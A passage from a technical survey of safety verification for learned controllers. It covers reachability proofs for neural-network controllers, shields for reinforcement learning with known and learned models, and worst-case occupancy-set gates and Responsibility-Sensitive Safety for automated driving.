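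In one encounter, the intruder approaches from behind and the aircraft is already moving clear of its path when the system commands a turn back into it. In another, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory flips from weak left to strong right shortly before the near-collision, as the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees. The direction has hardly changed, but the network's input jumps from one end of its range to the other, which Bak and Tran consider a likely cause. Checking one network at one moment cannot reveal such a sequence of events.

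Random testing finds some of these failures, but not their full range. Bak and Tran simulated encounters in batches of 1.5 million. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 unsafe cases on average, mostly with a slow protected aircraft and a fast intruder. When the altitude difference was changing, there was about one unsafe case in every 14 batches. In 150 million same-altitude simulations, no unsafe case had the protected aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 882. Developers had also judged such systems by how much they reduce the total number of near-collisions, but a system can reduce the total while causing some that would not otherwise have happened.

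Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system has no near-collisions when the protected aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, part of a design range of 100 to 1,200. The proof took 32 minutes. It checks separation only once a second, and it doesn't cover the original networks, which might advise something different between grid points. An engineer could close the second gap by installing the rounded controller, but as Bak and Tran observe, it would behave like a large lookup table, which is what the networks had replaced.

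### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Researchers compare tools for such problems in an annual competition, ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools on 12 benchmarks. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, JuliaReach uses Taylor models and zonotopes, CROWN-Reach combines linear relaxation with Taylor models, and immrax uses intervals and linear bounds. The table shows some of the results.

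| System | State variables | Controller (hidden layers × neurons) | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s | All four tools prove it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | CROWN-Reach proves it in 135 s, CORA in 412 s |
| Robot navigation, training on sets of states | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | All four tools prove it, in 2 to 33 s |
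| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | CORA proves it in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 3,466 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | No tool proves it |

The controllers in the competition have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, and the starting sets are often small. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor's behaviour only after the range of starting positions and speeds was shrunk a hundredfold. The tools proved and refuted almost the same cases as in 2025, and the results changed mainly in that JuliaReach became faster. The docking problem has only four variables but is hard because its safety rule is a speed limit that varies with the distance to the other spacecraft. The two navigation results suggest that training can help as much as a better verifier. CORA took 412 seconds on the first controller and 2.3 seconds on the second, which was trained on whole sets of states instead of single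 points.

VerticalCAS, a benchmark related to ACAS Xu, uses nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons, to issue climb and descent advisories. The test covers ten seconds and starts with the aircraft about 130 feet above the intruder and descending. At a descent rate of 19.5 feet per second, the tools run on the benchmark prove that the aircraft stays at least 100 feet from the intruder vertically, but at 25.5 feet per second and above, they find violations. The specification requires safety for any pilot response within certain limits, but the tools checked at most two fixed responses, in which the pilot always accelerates by the middle amount or always by the amount that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. A pilot who varied the response could produce a flight that neither case covers.

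A gate that ran such an analysis before every action could use a smaller starting set than these tests, because it would start from a measured state. With a fallback, it would also need to cover only a short time ahead. But it would have to finish within one control step. The quadrotor's controller acts every tenth of a second, and CORA's proof for five seconds of flight took 33 seconds.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) presented CLIPPER, which applies the branch-and-bound method of network verifiers to the whole loop. It treats the network and the equations of motion as one calculation and computes linear bounds through all of it. If the bounds are too loose, it can split a neuron or, at any time step, the set of states. On 12 problems from the 2025 competition, CLIPPER proved six of the eight properties that hold and computed reachable sets for the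 four systems that violate their specifications. The next best tool, CORA, handled eight of the 12 problems. The systems that CLIPPER proved safe had at most six state variables, and the proofs covered 20 to 50 time steps.

CLIPPER never split a neuron on these problems. In the unicycle test, which uses a simple model of a car, only seven of the controller's 500 neurons could change mode within the relevant range. Most of the error came from approximating the motion. CLIPPER returns its sets as boxes, and Akinwande and colleagues suspect that the wrapping effect explains why it did worse than CORA on some problems. On the unicycle, whose changing heading rotates the set, CLIPPER took 79 seconds and CORA took 13.

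Another way to limit the compounding is to take fewer steps forward. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) compute the last few steps backward from the goal or the unsafe states, then compare the forward and backward sets at the step where they meet. The backward set must include every state that might lead to danger if the aim is to prove that the system avoids it. A proof that the system reaches a goal needs an under-approximation, which includes only states that are certain to get there. For the unicycle with the largest network, computing 47 steps forward and three backward cut the time from 2,928 seconds to about 400 for each property. On an easy benchmark, the extra work made the proof three to five times slower. On a six-variable model of a rotating aircraft, the method helped with proving that the system avoids danger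 but not that it reaches the goal.

### Repairing the controller when the proof fails

When Astrée raised a false alarm, its engineers made the analysis more precise. With a neural controller, engineers can also change the controller until the existing analysis can prove it safe. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a method for this, called ReachECO.

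The action that needs changing may come well before the failure, as with the car too close to the wall to brake. ReachECO runs a forward analysis until a predicted set touches an unsafe state. It then goes back one step and looks for other actions that would have kept the system safe. If there are none, it goes back another step. Two repairs may require different actions in the same situation, so a solver searches for a single controller that satisfies all the repairs. ReachECO then repeats the forward analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect.

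ReachECO needs controllers that assign one fixed action to each cell of a grid, and it doesn't work on ordinary ReLU networks. Kresse and colleagues train their controllers by gradient descent but run them as digital circuits. ReachECO can change a circuit's action in chosen cells without changing it in any others.

In a cruise-control test, ReachECO repaired all five controllers. The predicted set eventually stopped growing, so the proof holds for all time, like one of Astrée's loop invariants. When ReachECO was given the exact set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, it took about 2 seconds and changed 8% of the cells. When it had to compute that set itself, it took 19 seconds and changed nearly 13%. In a docking test, it certified three controllers over more than 850 steps, from a larger starting region than the one in the competition. One controller needed no changes. The most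 heavily repaired had changes in fewer than 0.001% of its cells, and that proof took just over an hour.

In a third test, a car steered around obstacles. The original controller had no accident in 1,000 simulated drives, but the forward analysis found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. The simulated drives almost never entered some of those cells, so the changes there may have prevented a rare accident or merely removed a false alarm. Kresse and colleagues could not tell which. Either way, the repaired controller is proved safe in the model. If the alarm was false, the changes add a little unnecessary steering.

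### The equations are given

The organisers of these tests supply the equations of motion, and the proofs assume they are exact or nearly exact. CLIPPER can allow for disturbances, but only one of its competition problems, the unicycle, includes any: an error of at most 0.0001 in the acceleration. CLIPPER's proofs also apply to a version of the equations that advances in fixed time steps, so they don't cover what happens between steps.

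The same tools can analyse learned equations. In an example by Li and colleagues, a small network predicts how the state changes, and the verifier bounds the next state as it would any network's output. Safety filters for robots also use reachability inside a learned model's internal representation, as a later section describes. These bounds hold for the learned model, but not necessarily for the real system.

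Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on one system of this mixed kind, a car that brakes for an obstacle it sees through a camera. There are no equations for what a camera will show, so the test uses a second neural network that generates an image from the distance to the obstacle and four random numbers. An earlier analysis had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and could not show whether 3,868 of them were safe. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these. Some cells needed no analysis of the network, because drag would stop the car in time even if the controller never braked. The proofs that do depend on the images cover only images the generator can produce when its four random numbers are within 0.01 of zero, whereas a real camera may also show glare, rain or a dirty lens.

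## Shields for reinforcement learning, from known to learned models

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns to favour the actions that bring more reward. Some of these trials will be dangerous, and a penalty for crashing can only influence the agent after it has crashed. A shield is a gate that an engineer computes in advance from a model of the environment and a formal safety rule. It determines which actions the agent may take in each situation, so it can protect the agent from the first trial. The computation doesn't depend on how the agent learns.

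The tests in the previous section combined a learned controller with equations of motion that the organisers supplied. The first shields also relied on a hand-written model. Later shields replace parts of that model with measurements. For some small systems, researchers have proved an upper bound on the probability that the learned model leaves out the real behaviour.

### From a safety rule to a list of allowed actions

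*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning. One of its examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to use as little energy as possible. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second. Up to 1 litre flows out each second whether the valve is open or not. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

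The engineer writes these rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment from now on" and X means "at the next moment", so G(level < 100) forbids an overflow. The rule for closing the valve is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

If the valve is open now and closed one second from now, it must still be closed two and three seconds from now. The method accepts only rules whose violations always show up within a finite number of steps. An algorithm can turn any such rule into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that follows events step by step and enters an error state when they break the rule.

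The world model is another automaton, which describes how the water level can change. It leaves out the heater, whose energy use the agent has to learn. If the tank holds 50 litres and the valve is open, the level a second later can be anything from 50 to 52 litres. The automaton assigns these outcomes no probabilities, but it must include every outcome the real tank could produce, so it is an over-approximation.

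Together, the two automata define a game. In each turn, the environment makes any move that the world model permits, and the agent chooses an action. The agent loses if the play ever breaks the safety rule. Its winning region, W, contains every game state from which it can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. To find W, the algorithm starts with all the safe states and removes any from which the environment can force the play out of the set. It repeats this until there is nothing left to remove. If δ(g, l, a) is the game state that follows g after observation l and action a, the shield allows exactly the actions

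{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}.

The tank's game has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because an opened valve must stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it at 3 could empty the tank before the valve is allowed to open again.

The winning region resembles the recoverable set but doesn't depend on one chosen fallback. A gate with braking as its fallback refuses to let the robot drive over the level crossing, but a shield would allow it, because a robot on the rails can stay safe by continuing to drive. But the algorithm has to work through every state of the game in advance, whereas a gate with a fallback only predicts what happens from the current state.

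### Minimally restrictive shields

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield is minimally restrictive, meaning that it forbids an action only if the action could endanger safety in some environment that fits the world model. After a forbidden action, the environment has a way to force a violation. In an environment where everything the world model permits has some chance of happening, the action could therefore lead to a violation no matter what the agent did next. Neither the world model nor the observations so far rule out this environment, so the shield must forbid the action.

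All of the shield's false alarms therefore come from the world model. If at least half a litre always flowed out of the real tank each second, the agent could safely open the valve at 94 litres, but the shield would still block the action unless the model were tighter.

A model that leaves out real behaviour can instead cause the shield to stop blocking actions. Suppose 3 litres flow into the tank in one second, which is impossible under the model. The proof covers only environments that fit the model, so the construction counts the game as won from that point on, and the shield allows every action. An engineer could use the mismatch as a signal to switch to a fallback, but the shield itself doesn't include one.

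Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four settings, and every reported time for computing a shield was at most 2 seconds. In a grid world with walls and bombs, only the unshielded agents incurred penalties. Raising the penalty for unsafe actions kept the agent from reaching the highest reward. A simulated car with a neural-network controller never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield made the agent surface before its oxygen ran out and did not change its performance. With the water tank, shielded agents found the best policy (rule for choosing actions) much sooner than unshielded ones.

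These results show that a shield need not slow learning down. They are weaker evidence about how hard it is to obtain a correct model, because the experimenters had built or could inspect every environment. In *Seaquest*, the agent saw only the screen, but the shield read the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator.

The shield also has to stay on after training, because an agent that receives the reward for the shield's replacement action may learn to keep proposing the unsafe one. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) note in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* that a robot may oscillate or get stuck at the edge of the safe region if the shield intervenes only at the last moment. Their shield intervenes several moves earlier and simulates the possible continuations to find a replacement that still leads towards the goal.

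### Probabilistic shields

A rule that something must never happen can be too strict. If a robot's wheels might slip near a staircase, however rarely, the shield has to forbid every move where a slip could cause a fall. A probabilistic shield instead allows moves that carry a small risk. Its world model is a Markov decision process, which gives the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′.

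Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual recipe. The risk of an action is the probability that the agent breaks the safety rule if it takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · m(s′).

The sum runs over all next states, and m(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from s′. The shield allows every action whose risk is within a threshold. If no action meets the threshold, it allows only the least risky actions. Pranger and Könighofer's software computes these risks and connects the shield to standard learning programs, but the user has to supply the model.

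The threshold applies to each action separately, so the risks can accumulate. Suppose a robot's route has 20 shortcuts, each with a 4% chance of a crash. A shield with a 5% threshold allows all of them, but a robot that takes them all crashes with probability 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows that standard probabilistic shields fail to guarantee a limit on the overall risk for this reason.

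They also prove that no shield of the usual kind can guarantee such a limit and still allow every policy that respects it. Suppose a robot enters a left or a right corridor with equal probability. Each corridor has a safe route and a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the specification permits a crash probability of 50%. A robot that would take the shortcut in only one corridor meets this limit, but a robot that would take it in both always crashes. When a robot heads for the left shortcut, the shield cannot observe what it would have done on the right. A shield that allows both shortcuts is therefore unsafe, and a shield that blocks either one interferes with a robot that would take only that shortcut and so meets the specification.

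With a limit of zero this conflict disappears, which is why the original shields could be both safe and minimally restrictive. For other limits, Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the states it could have reached by chance but did not. It allows every safe policy, but also some unsafe ones. A pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour in those states, which makes it safe, but in their tests it allowed no more than a shield that forbids all avoidable risk.

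The most useful compromise is a saturated shield, which is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any further policy. In the corridor example, one saturated shield allows only the left shortcut and another allows only the right. Heck and colleagues work towards such a shield by going through a record of the agent's choices and allowing each one only if the shield stays safe. In a drone-delivery test with a crash probability limit of 20%, a strict shield allowed 21% of the choices of an agent that ignored safety. The shield built from the record allowed 66%, and the agent's crash probability was exactly 20%. A shield with a threshold for each action allowed all the choices, and the crash probability was 24%. For an agent that moved at random, the shield built from the record allowed no more choices than the strict one, 72% in both cases.

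The order of the record matters because a choice that the shield allows early can use up the permitted risk that a more useful choice would have needed. The shield can also be updated to allow more choices while the agent is in use, but only between episodes (complete runs of the task). Suppose chance sends a robot into either a left or a right corridor, each with a shortcut. If the shield were updated during a run, the robot could gain permission for the shortcut in whichever corridor it entered, because the other shortcut was still blocked, so it would crash in either case.

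### Probabilities known only as ranges

Heck and colleagues assume that every probability is known exactly. In practice, an engineer often has only a count, such as 20 slips in 1,000 trials of a turn on a ledge. The observed slip rate is 2%, but the true rate could be higher.

Hoeffding's inequality turns the count into a range. If the trials are independent and the true rate stays the same, then with probability at least 1 − δ the observed rate after n trials differs from the true one by no more than

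√(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. With 1,000 trials, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so the upper bound on the slip rate is 6.3%. If every slip means a fall and the limit is 5%, the shield must refuse the turn. If the robot slips 200 times in 10,000 trials, the observed rate is still 2%, but the margin falls to 1.4 points and the upper bound to 3.4%. The shield now allows the turn, only because there is more data. At this observed rate, about 2,050 trials would have been enough to allow it.

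A model has many transitions, and their ranges must all be correct at once. To be 95% confident in 1,000 ranges together, an engineer can divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among them. The turn then needs about 5,900 trials instead of 2,050. The number of trials grows slowly because δ appears inside a logarithm, but every action in every state needs its own trials.

The choice of bound also affects which actions the shield blocks. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin whatever the true rate, so it is loose for rare events. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact distribution of the count and puts the upper bound for 20 slips in 1,000 trials at about 3.1%. With that bound, the shield would have allowed the turn after the first 1,000 trials. Like Astrée's specialised domains, the tighter bound removes a false alarm without weakening the proof.

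Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from such ranges. Their model is a robust Markov decision process, which gives each state and action a set of possible probability distributions, 𝒫(s, a), instead of a single one. The shield must keep the agent safe even if the worst distribution in each set is the true one. The lowest risk that the agent can guarantee from state s is the smallest solution of

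β(s) = min over a of max over P ∈ 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) β(s′),

with β(s) = 1 wherever the agent has already broken the rule. The maximum picks the worst distribution for each action, and the minimum picks the action that is safest against it. A function that is at least as large as the right-hand side in every state is also a valid upper bound on the risk. Like a loop invariant in Astrée, it need not be exact to be sound.

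To control the total risk, the shield keeps a violation budget, which starts at p, the permitted probability of breaking the rule. With each action, the agent assigns a budget to every state that might come next. Each of these budgets must be at least β, the lowest guaranteed risk from that state, and their average under the worst distribution must not exceed the current budget. Suppose the current budget is 5%, and an action takes a robot onto a ramp with a probability between 5% and 10%, and otherwise onto level floor. If β is 30% on the ramp and zero on the floor, the agent can assign 30% to the ramp and 2.2% to the floor. In the worst case the average is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2.2%, which is just under 5%, so the shield allows the action.

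Assigning budgets also solves the two-corridor problem. Before chance sends the robot left or right, the agent can give the left corridor a budget of 100% and the right one 0%. The shield then has the information it lacked about the other branch.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield is sound, meaning that any policy it allows breaks the rule with probability at most p for every choice of distributions from the sets. The agent also always has an allowed action. A second theorem shows that the shield is close to optimal. For every policy that is safe under all these distributions, some allowed policy earns nearly the same reward, and the difference vanishes if β is exact. When the shield uses a simplified model, this theorem also requires that the simplified history of a run determine the full history.

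The soundness result carries over to the real environment if the environment's true probabilities lie in the learned sets. With Clopper–Pearson intervals at an overall confidence of 95%, they do so with probability at least 95%. This probability is separate from p, which limits the risk that remains when the sets do contain the true probabilities. With more samples the sets shrink, and the best reward under the shield approaches the best that any safe policy could earn. However, the general bound on one term in the error grows exponentially with the number of states, so the theorem is of little use for estimating how many samples a project needs.

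The experiments covered two versions each of a grid world, a media-streaming task and the game *Pacman*, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With too few samples, the sets were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. With slightly more, the agent was safe but earned poor returns (total rewards). As the samples increased further, its returns rose to nearly those of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities. An agent whose shield treated the observed frequencies as exact often earned high returns but frequently broke the safety limit at small and moderate sample sizes. The safety measurements used only 15 episodes at a time over three training runs, too few to tell a 95% success rate from 99%, so the proof is the main evidence for the guarantee.

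Simplifying the states keeps the number of samples manageable. In *Pacman*, 28 free cells may each hold a coin, which gives up to 2²⁸ coin arrangements for each position of the player and the ghost. Coins don't affect safety, so the shield ignores them and needs only 4,624 states. Taking 20,000 samples in each state would still require more than 92 million simulated moves for each player action.

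Sampling cannot show that an event is impossible. A robot that has never slipped sideways in 10,000 trials might still do so once in a million. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either a complete list of possible transitions or a known minimum probability for every possible transition. Both are assumptions about the environment that the data cannot confirm.

### Learning the model while the shield is in use

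Those experiments sampled every action in a simulator before training began. Without a simulator, the agent must collect the data in the real environment, where mistakes matter. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) start with no data and recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes as the agent learns.

This approach can prevent the agent from learning how risky an action is. If the estimated risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action. The agent then never tries it, so the range never narrows. An optimistic shield uses the 10% and allows the action, but the true risk may be 30%. Brorholt and colleagues mostly use a robust shield and let the agent choose at random among all actions, including blocked ones, on 5% of its steps. The agent missed better routes in two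 of the five test environments when it didn't take these random steps, but taking them means that nothing guarantees its safety during training.

In one test, the agent must collect rewards near a gravity well without falling in. Without a shield, it earned a return of 30.4, but 99% of its episodes were unsafe. With a shield based on the true probabilities, it earned 19.9, and 4.5% were unsafe. With the learned shield, 4.0% were unsafe, but the return fell to 8.3, so not knowing the probabilities reduced the shielded agent's return by more than half.

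Results also depended on how many steps ahead the shield calculated the risk. Each shield had a 5% threshold. In the crossroads test, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows it for 100 steps.

| Steps ahead | Gravity well: return | Gravity well: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: return | Crossroads: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.6 | 47.1% | 9.6 | 40.1% |
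| 25 | 22.2 | 21.5% | 9.6 | 40.1% |
| 50 | 19.4 | 13.2% | 9.6 | 40.1% |
| 100 | 8.3 | 4.0% | 5.1 | 0.0% |
| 200 | 1.2 | 1.5% | 5.1 | 0.0% |

Caution about the unknown did not always make the agent safer. In an aircraft collision-avoidance test, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% threshold. The agent had found an imperfect route early, and the data it gathered there narrowed the ranges along that route. Unexplored routes looked riskier by comparison, so the shield kept the agent on the first one even if a safer route existed. Brorholt and colleagues' default method for estimating the ranges also has no statistical guarantee. Another method they tried, based on Hoeffding's inequality, has one but needs more data.

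*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes how the guarantee weakens as knowledge of the environment decreases. The system trains one policy to earn rewards and another to avoid violations, which serves as the fallback. If the transition probabilities are known, the guarantee holds from the start of training. If the system estimates them from data, the guarantee is statistical. If it learns the risk of each action directly, without a model, the paper proves only that the estimates eventually converge, which provides little assurance of safety before then.

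### Gaussian processes and a recovery policy

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so a table cannot list every state of a physical system. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead uses a Gaussian process, a model that predicts the next state together with a variance. The model is based on the assumption that similar states and actions lead to similar changes, so its variance is small near past measurements and grows further away from them.

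The shield applies the same test as the gates with a fallback. Its fallback is a backup controller, which may need several steps to bring the system into an invariant set, one that the system never leaves under the backup's control. Because each prediction is uncertain, the shield calculates a region that should contain the true state with high probability. These regions must stay within the safe set and reach the invariant set.

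Each check has a small chance εₜ of being wrong. The chance that any of them is wrong is at most the sum of the εₜ, so Goodall and Belardinelli require this sum to stay within the total permitted risk ε. For a total risk of 1% over 1,000 steps, each check must be correct with probability 99.999%. A statistical model is hard to test at that level because the relevant errors almost never appear in the data.

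The proof also assumes that the backup controller and its invariant set are given and that the disturbances have known limits. Goodall and Belardinelli compute the invariant set by over-approximating where the backup can take the system, which requires some model of the motion in that region. The method therefore starts from a region that an engineer already understands and learns how the system behaves further out. The guarantee holds only if the Gaussian process is calibrated. If a patch of ice makes the motion change abruptly, its smoothness assumption fails, and its variance may be far too small there.

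### Known states in an unchanging world

All these shields need to know the system's current state. In the finite models, an engineer lists the states in advance, and the shield observes the current one exactly. The Gaussian-process shield tolerates noisy sensors, but someone must still choose what to measure and know how large the noise is. If the ledge is slippery only when wet and the model has no variable for water, the shield combines wet and dry trials into a single slip rate, which is too low for wet days. Robots that rely on cameras have to learn the state description as well, as the section on learned latent world models explains.

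The world's probabilities must also stay the same. Brorholt and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and the statistical bounds depend on it too. Suppose the robot slipped 200 times in its 10,000 trials, and the ledge then wears down until the true slip rate is 8%. After another 1,000 turns, the robot will have slipped about 280 times in 11,000. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the combined data, gives an upper bound of 3.8%, so the shield still allows the turn under its 5% limit. With more old data, the shield would react even more slowly. An engineer can discard old trials, but then the ranges widen and the shield blocks more actions. The 95% confidence level accounts only for sampling error. It leaves out uncertainty about whether a fixed slip rate is the right model of the ledge, which the Bayesian methods in a later section are meant to measure.

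## Automated driving: worst-case models of other road users

The statistical shields in the previous section learned how an environment behaves by repeating the same action many times. An automated car cannot do that with the driver in the next lane, whom it may meet only once. Its gate can instead assume limits on how other road users move, such as a top speed and a maximum braking rate, and check the car's plan against every motion within those limits, without predicting which one will occur.

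It is difficult to decide how wide the limits should be. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning* (Koschi, 2021) compares several choices. A model of the most likely behaviour leaves the car plenty of room but may miss what actually happens. A model of every physically possible motion avoids this problem, but it always includes an oncoming car veering across the centre line, so the automated car could never safely pass one on a two-lane road. Koschi therefore includes only the physically possible motions that traffic rules permit.

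### Occupancy sets

Koschi worked in Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich, which has developed this approach since 2014. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) reports a trial of an early version on a test car, and *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version. For each road user that the sensors detect, the program starts from a set of positions and speeds wide enough to cover measurement error. It then computes an occupancy set for each coming time interval, which contains everywhere that road user could be during the interval.

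Suppose a car is moving at 10 m/s and can speed up or slow down by at most 5 m/s². After one second it will be between 7.5 and 12.5 m further on. After four seconds it could be anywhere from 10 m, if it braked to a stop, to 80 m from where it started, so the range has grown from 5 m to 70 m.

The program then removes motions that traffic rules forbid. Vehicles may not reverse, leave the road, change into an oncoming lane or exceed the speed limit by more than a chosen factor. Pedestrians may enter the road at a crossing. Elsewhere, they may cross roughly at a right angle if already walking towards the road, or use a strip at its edge if walking alongside it. In the example, a top speed of 15 m/s would reduce the furthest reachable distance after four seconds from 80 to 57.5 m. Leaving out a rule makes the car more cautious, but it still accounts for every legal motion.

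Deleting just the illegal positions leaves some places that a car could reach only by breaking a rule on the way. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) presents a method for removing more of the illegal behaviour. On a road with a no-passing sign, the method produced a smaller set that still contained every legal motion. The smaller set gives the automated car a better chance of finding a safe path while remaining sound.

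Koschi's program adds a phantom car or pedestrian wherever the edge of the visible area could hide a real one, and predicts its motions too. Busy scenes take longer to analyse, so in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff start with coarse but sound sets that are quick to compute, then refine them while time remains.

### A safe stop before every move

Because occupancy sets grow quickly, few plans stay clear of them for long. Pek and colleagues therefore use the same test as the fallback gates in the first section. They check only a short first part of each plan and the fail-safe trajectory that follows it. The fail-safe trajectory must avoid every occupancy set and end with the car stopped where stopping is allowed, which rules out the middle of a junction. If either part fails, the car continues with the last plan that passed.

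The fail-safe trajectory can include swerving or changing lanes as well as braking. The program works out which positions the car can reach without touching an occupancy set, chooses a corridor through them and fits a smooth path inside it.

Braking more gently makes the gate refuse more actions. From 10 m/s, a car needs 2.5 seconds to stop at 4 m/s² and 5 seconds at 2 m/s². With no speed limit, the range of the other car in the example grows from about 31 m to just over 100 m over the longer time. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses 4 m/s² as a compromise between comfort and excessive caution.

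### Tests with recorded traffic

Pek and colleagues recorded real traffic from a BMW and applied their method to the recordings. They combined the gate with three planners, one of which ignored all other road users. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, the gate made the car stop before the junction with every planner. With the planner that ignored traffic, the car braked at up to 6 m/s² and waited less than two seconds. In a second scene, a pedestrian looking at his phone crossed in front of the car. The gate prevented a collision each time. The car averaged 6.36 m/s with the planner that ignored traffic and 6.09 m/s with one that took traffic into account. Each check took 177 milliseconds on average.

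The people in a recording cannot react when the simulated car drives differently from the real one. The researchers had also loosened the rules for the pedestrian with the phone so that his occupancy set included crossing the road. A car in traffic would have to recognise such a pedestrian itself or make the same allowance for everyone.

Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* reports 127 driving experiments with a BMW. The obstacles were foam dummies or simulated road users. In one experiment, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. The car avoided a collision in every experiment.

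They also measured how often the gate would interfere with ordinary driving. A person drove a 17 km route between Munich and a suburb four times in afternoon traffic, and the gate later checked the driver's control inputs as if a planner had proposed them. On the drive with the most refusals, it refused 101 of 6,157 checks, or 1.64%. Pek and Althoff examined each refusal and judged just under half of them justified. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

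| Reason for refusal | Judged justified? | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | Yes | 26 |
| Too much uncertainty about the surroundings | Yes | 18 |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | Yes | 3 |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the model | No | 33 |
| Optimiser failed to find a path | No | 14 |
| Vehicle ahead left the mapped area | No | 7 |

The gate thus refused about 0.9% of the safe actions. If all 18 uncertain cases were harmless, the figure would be 1.2%. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. Adding the missing right-of-way rules could remove most of the false alarms while still covering every legal motion. However, the driver had the right of way on most of the route, so the test is weak evidence about merging or turning across traffic, where a cautious car has the most trouble.

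The driving experiments set fairly narrow limits on other road users. Vehicles could accelerate or brake at no more than 5 m/s², although many cars can brake at 8 m/s² or more on a dry road. Pedestrians could move at no more than 2 m/s, so a child running after a ball could leave the occupancy set. When the program detects someone breaking a rule, it widens that person's set from then on, but a safe stop may no longer be possible by that point.

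The same kind of gate can check newer planners. *SanDRA* (2025) applies set-based prediction and fail-safe plans to driving decisions that a language model proposes. Its guarantee also depends on other road users following the assumed traffic rules.

### The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) bases its limits on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed RSS at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. Their 2017 paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, formalises five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on the right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

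The rule against hitting someone from behind requires a safe following distance. Suppose a rear car at speed v_r follows a front car at speed v_f. In the worst case, the front car brakes at the highest rate the model allows, b_f. The rear car takes time ρ to react and may accelerate at rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_r.

The front car stops after v_f²/(2b_f) metres. The rear car travels v_r ρ + ½aρ² metres during the response time and is then moving at v_r + aρ, so it needs another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) metres to stop. RSS assumes that b_r is lower than b_f. Once the two cars have the same speed, the front car is therefore always the slower one, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. It is enough to make sure that some gap remains at that point, so the minimum safe distance is

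d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if this is negative.

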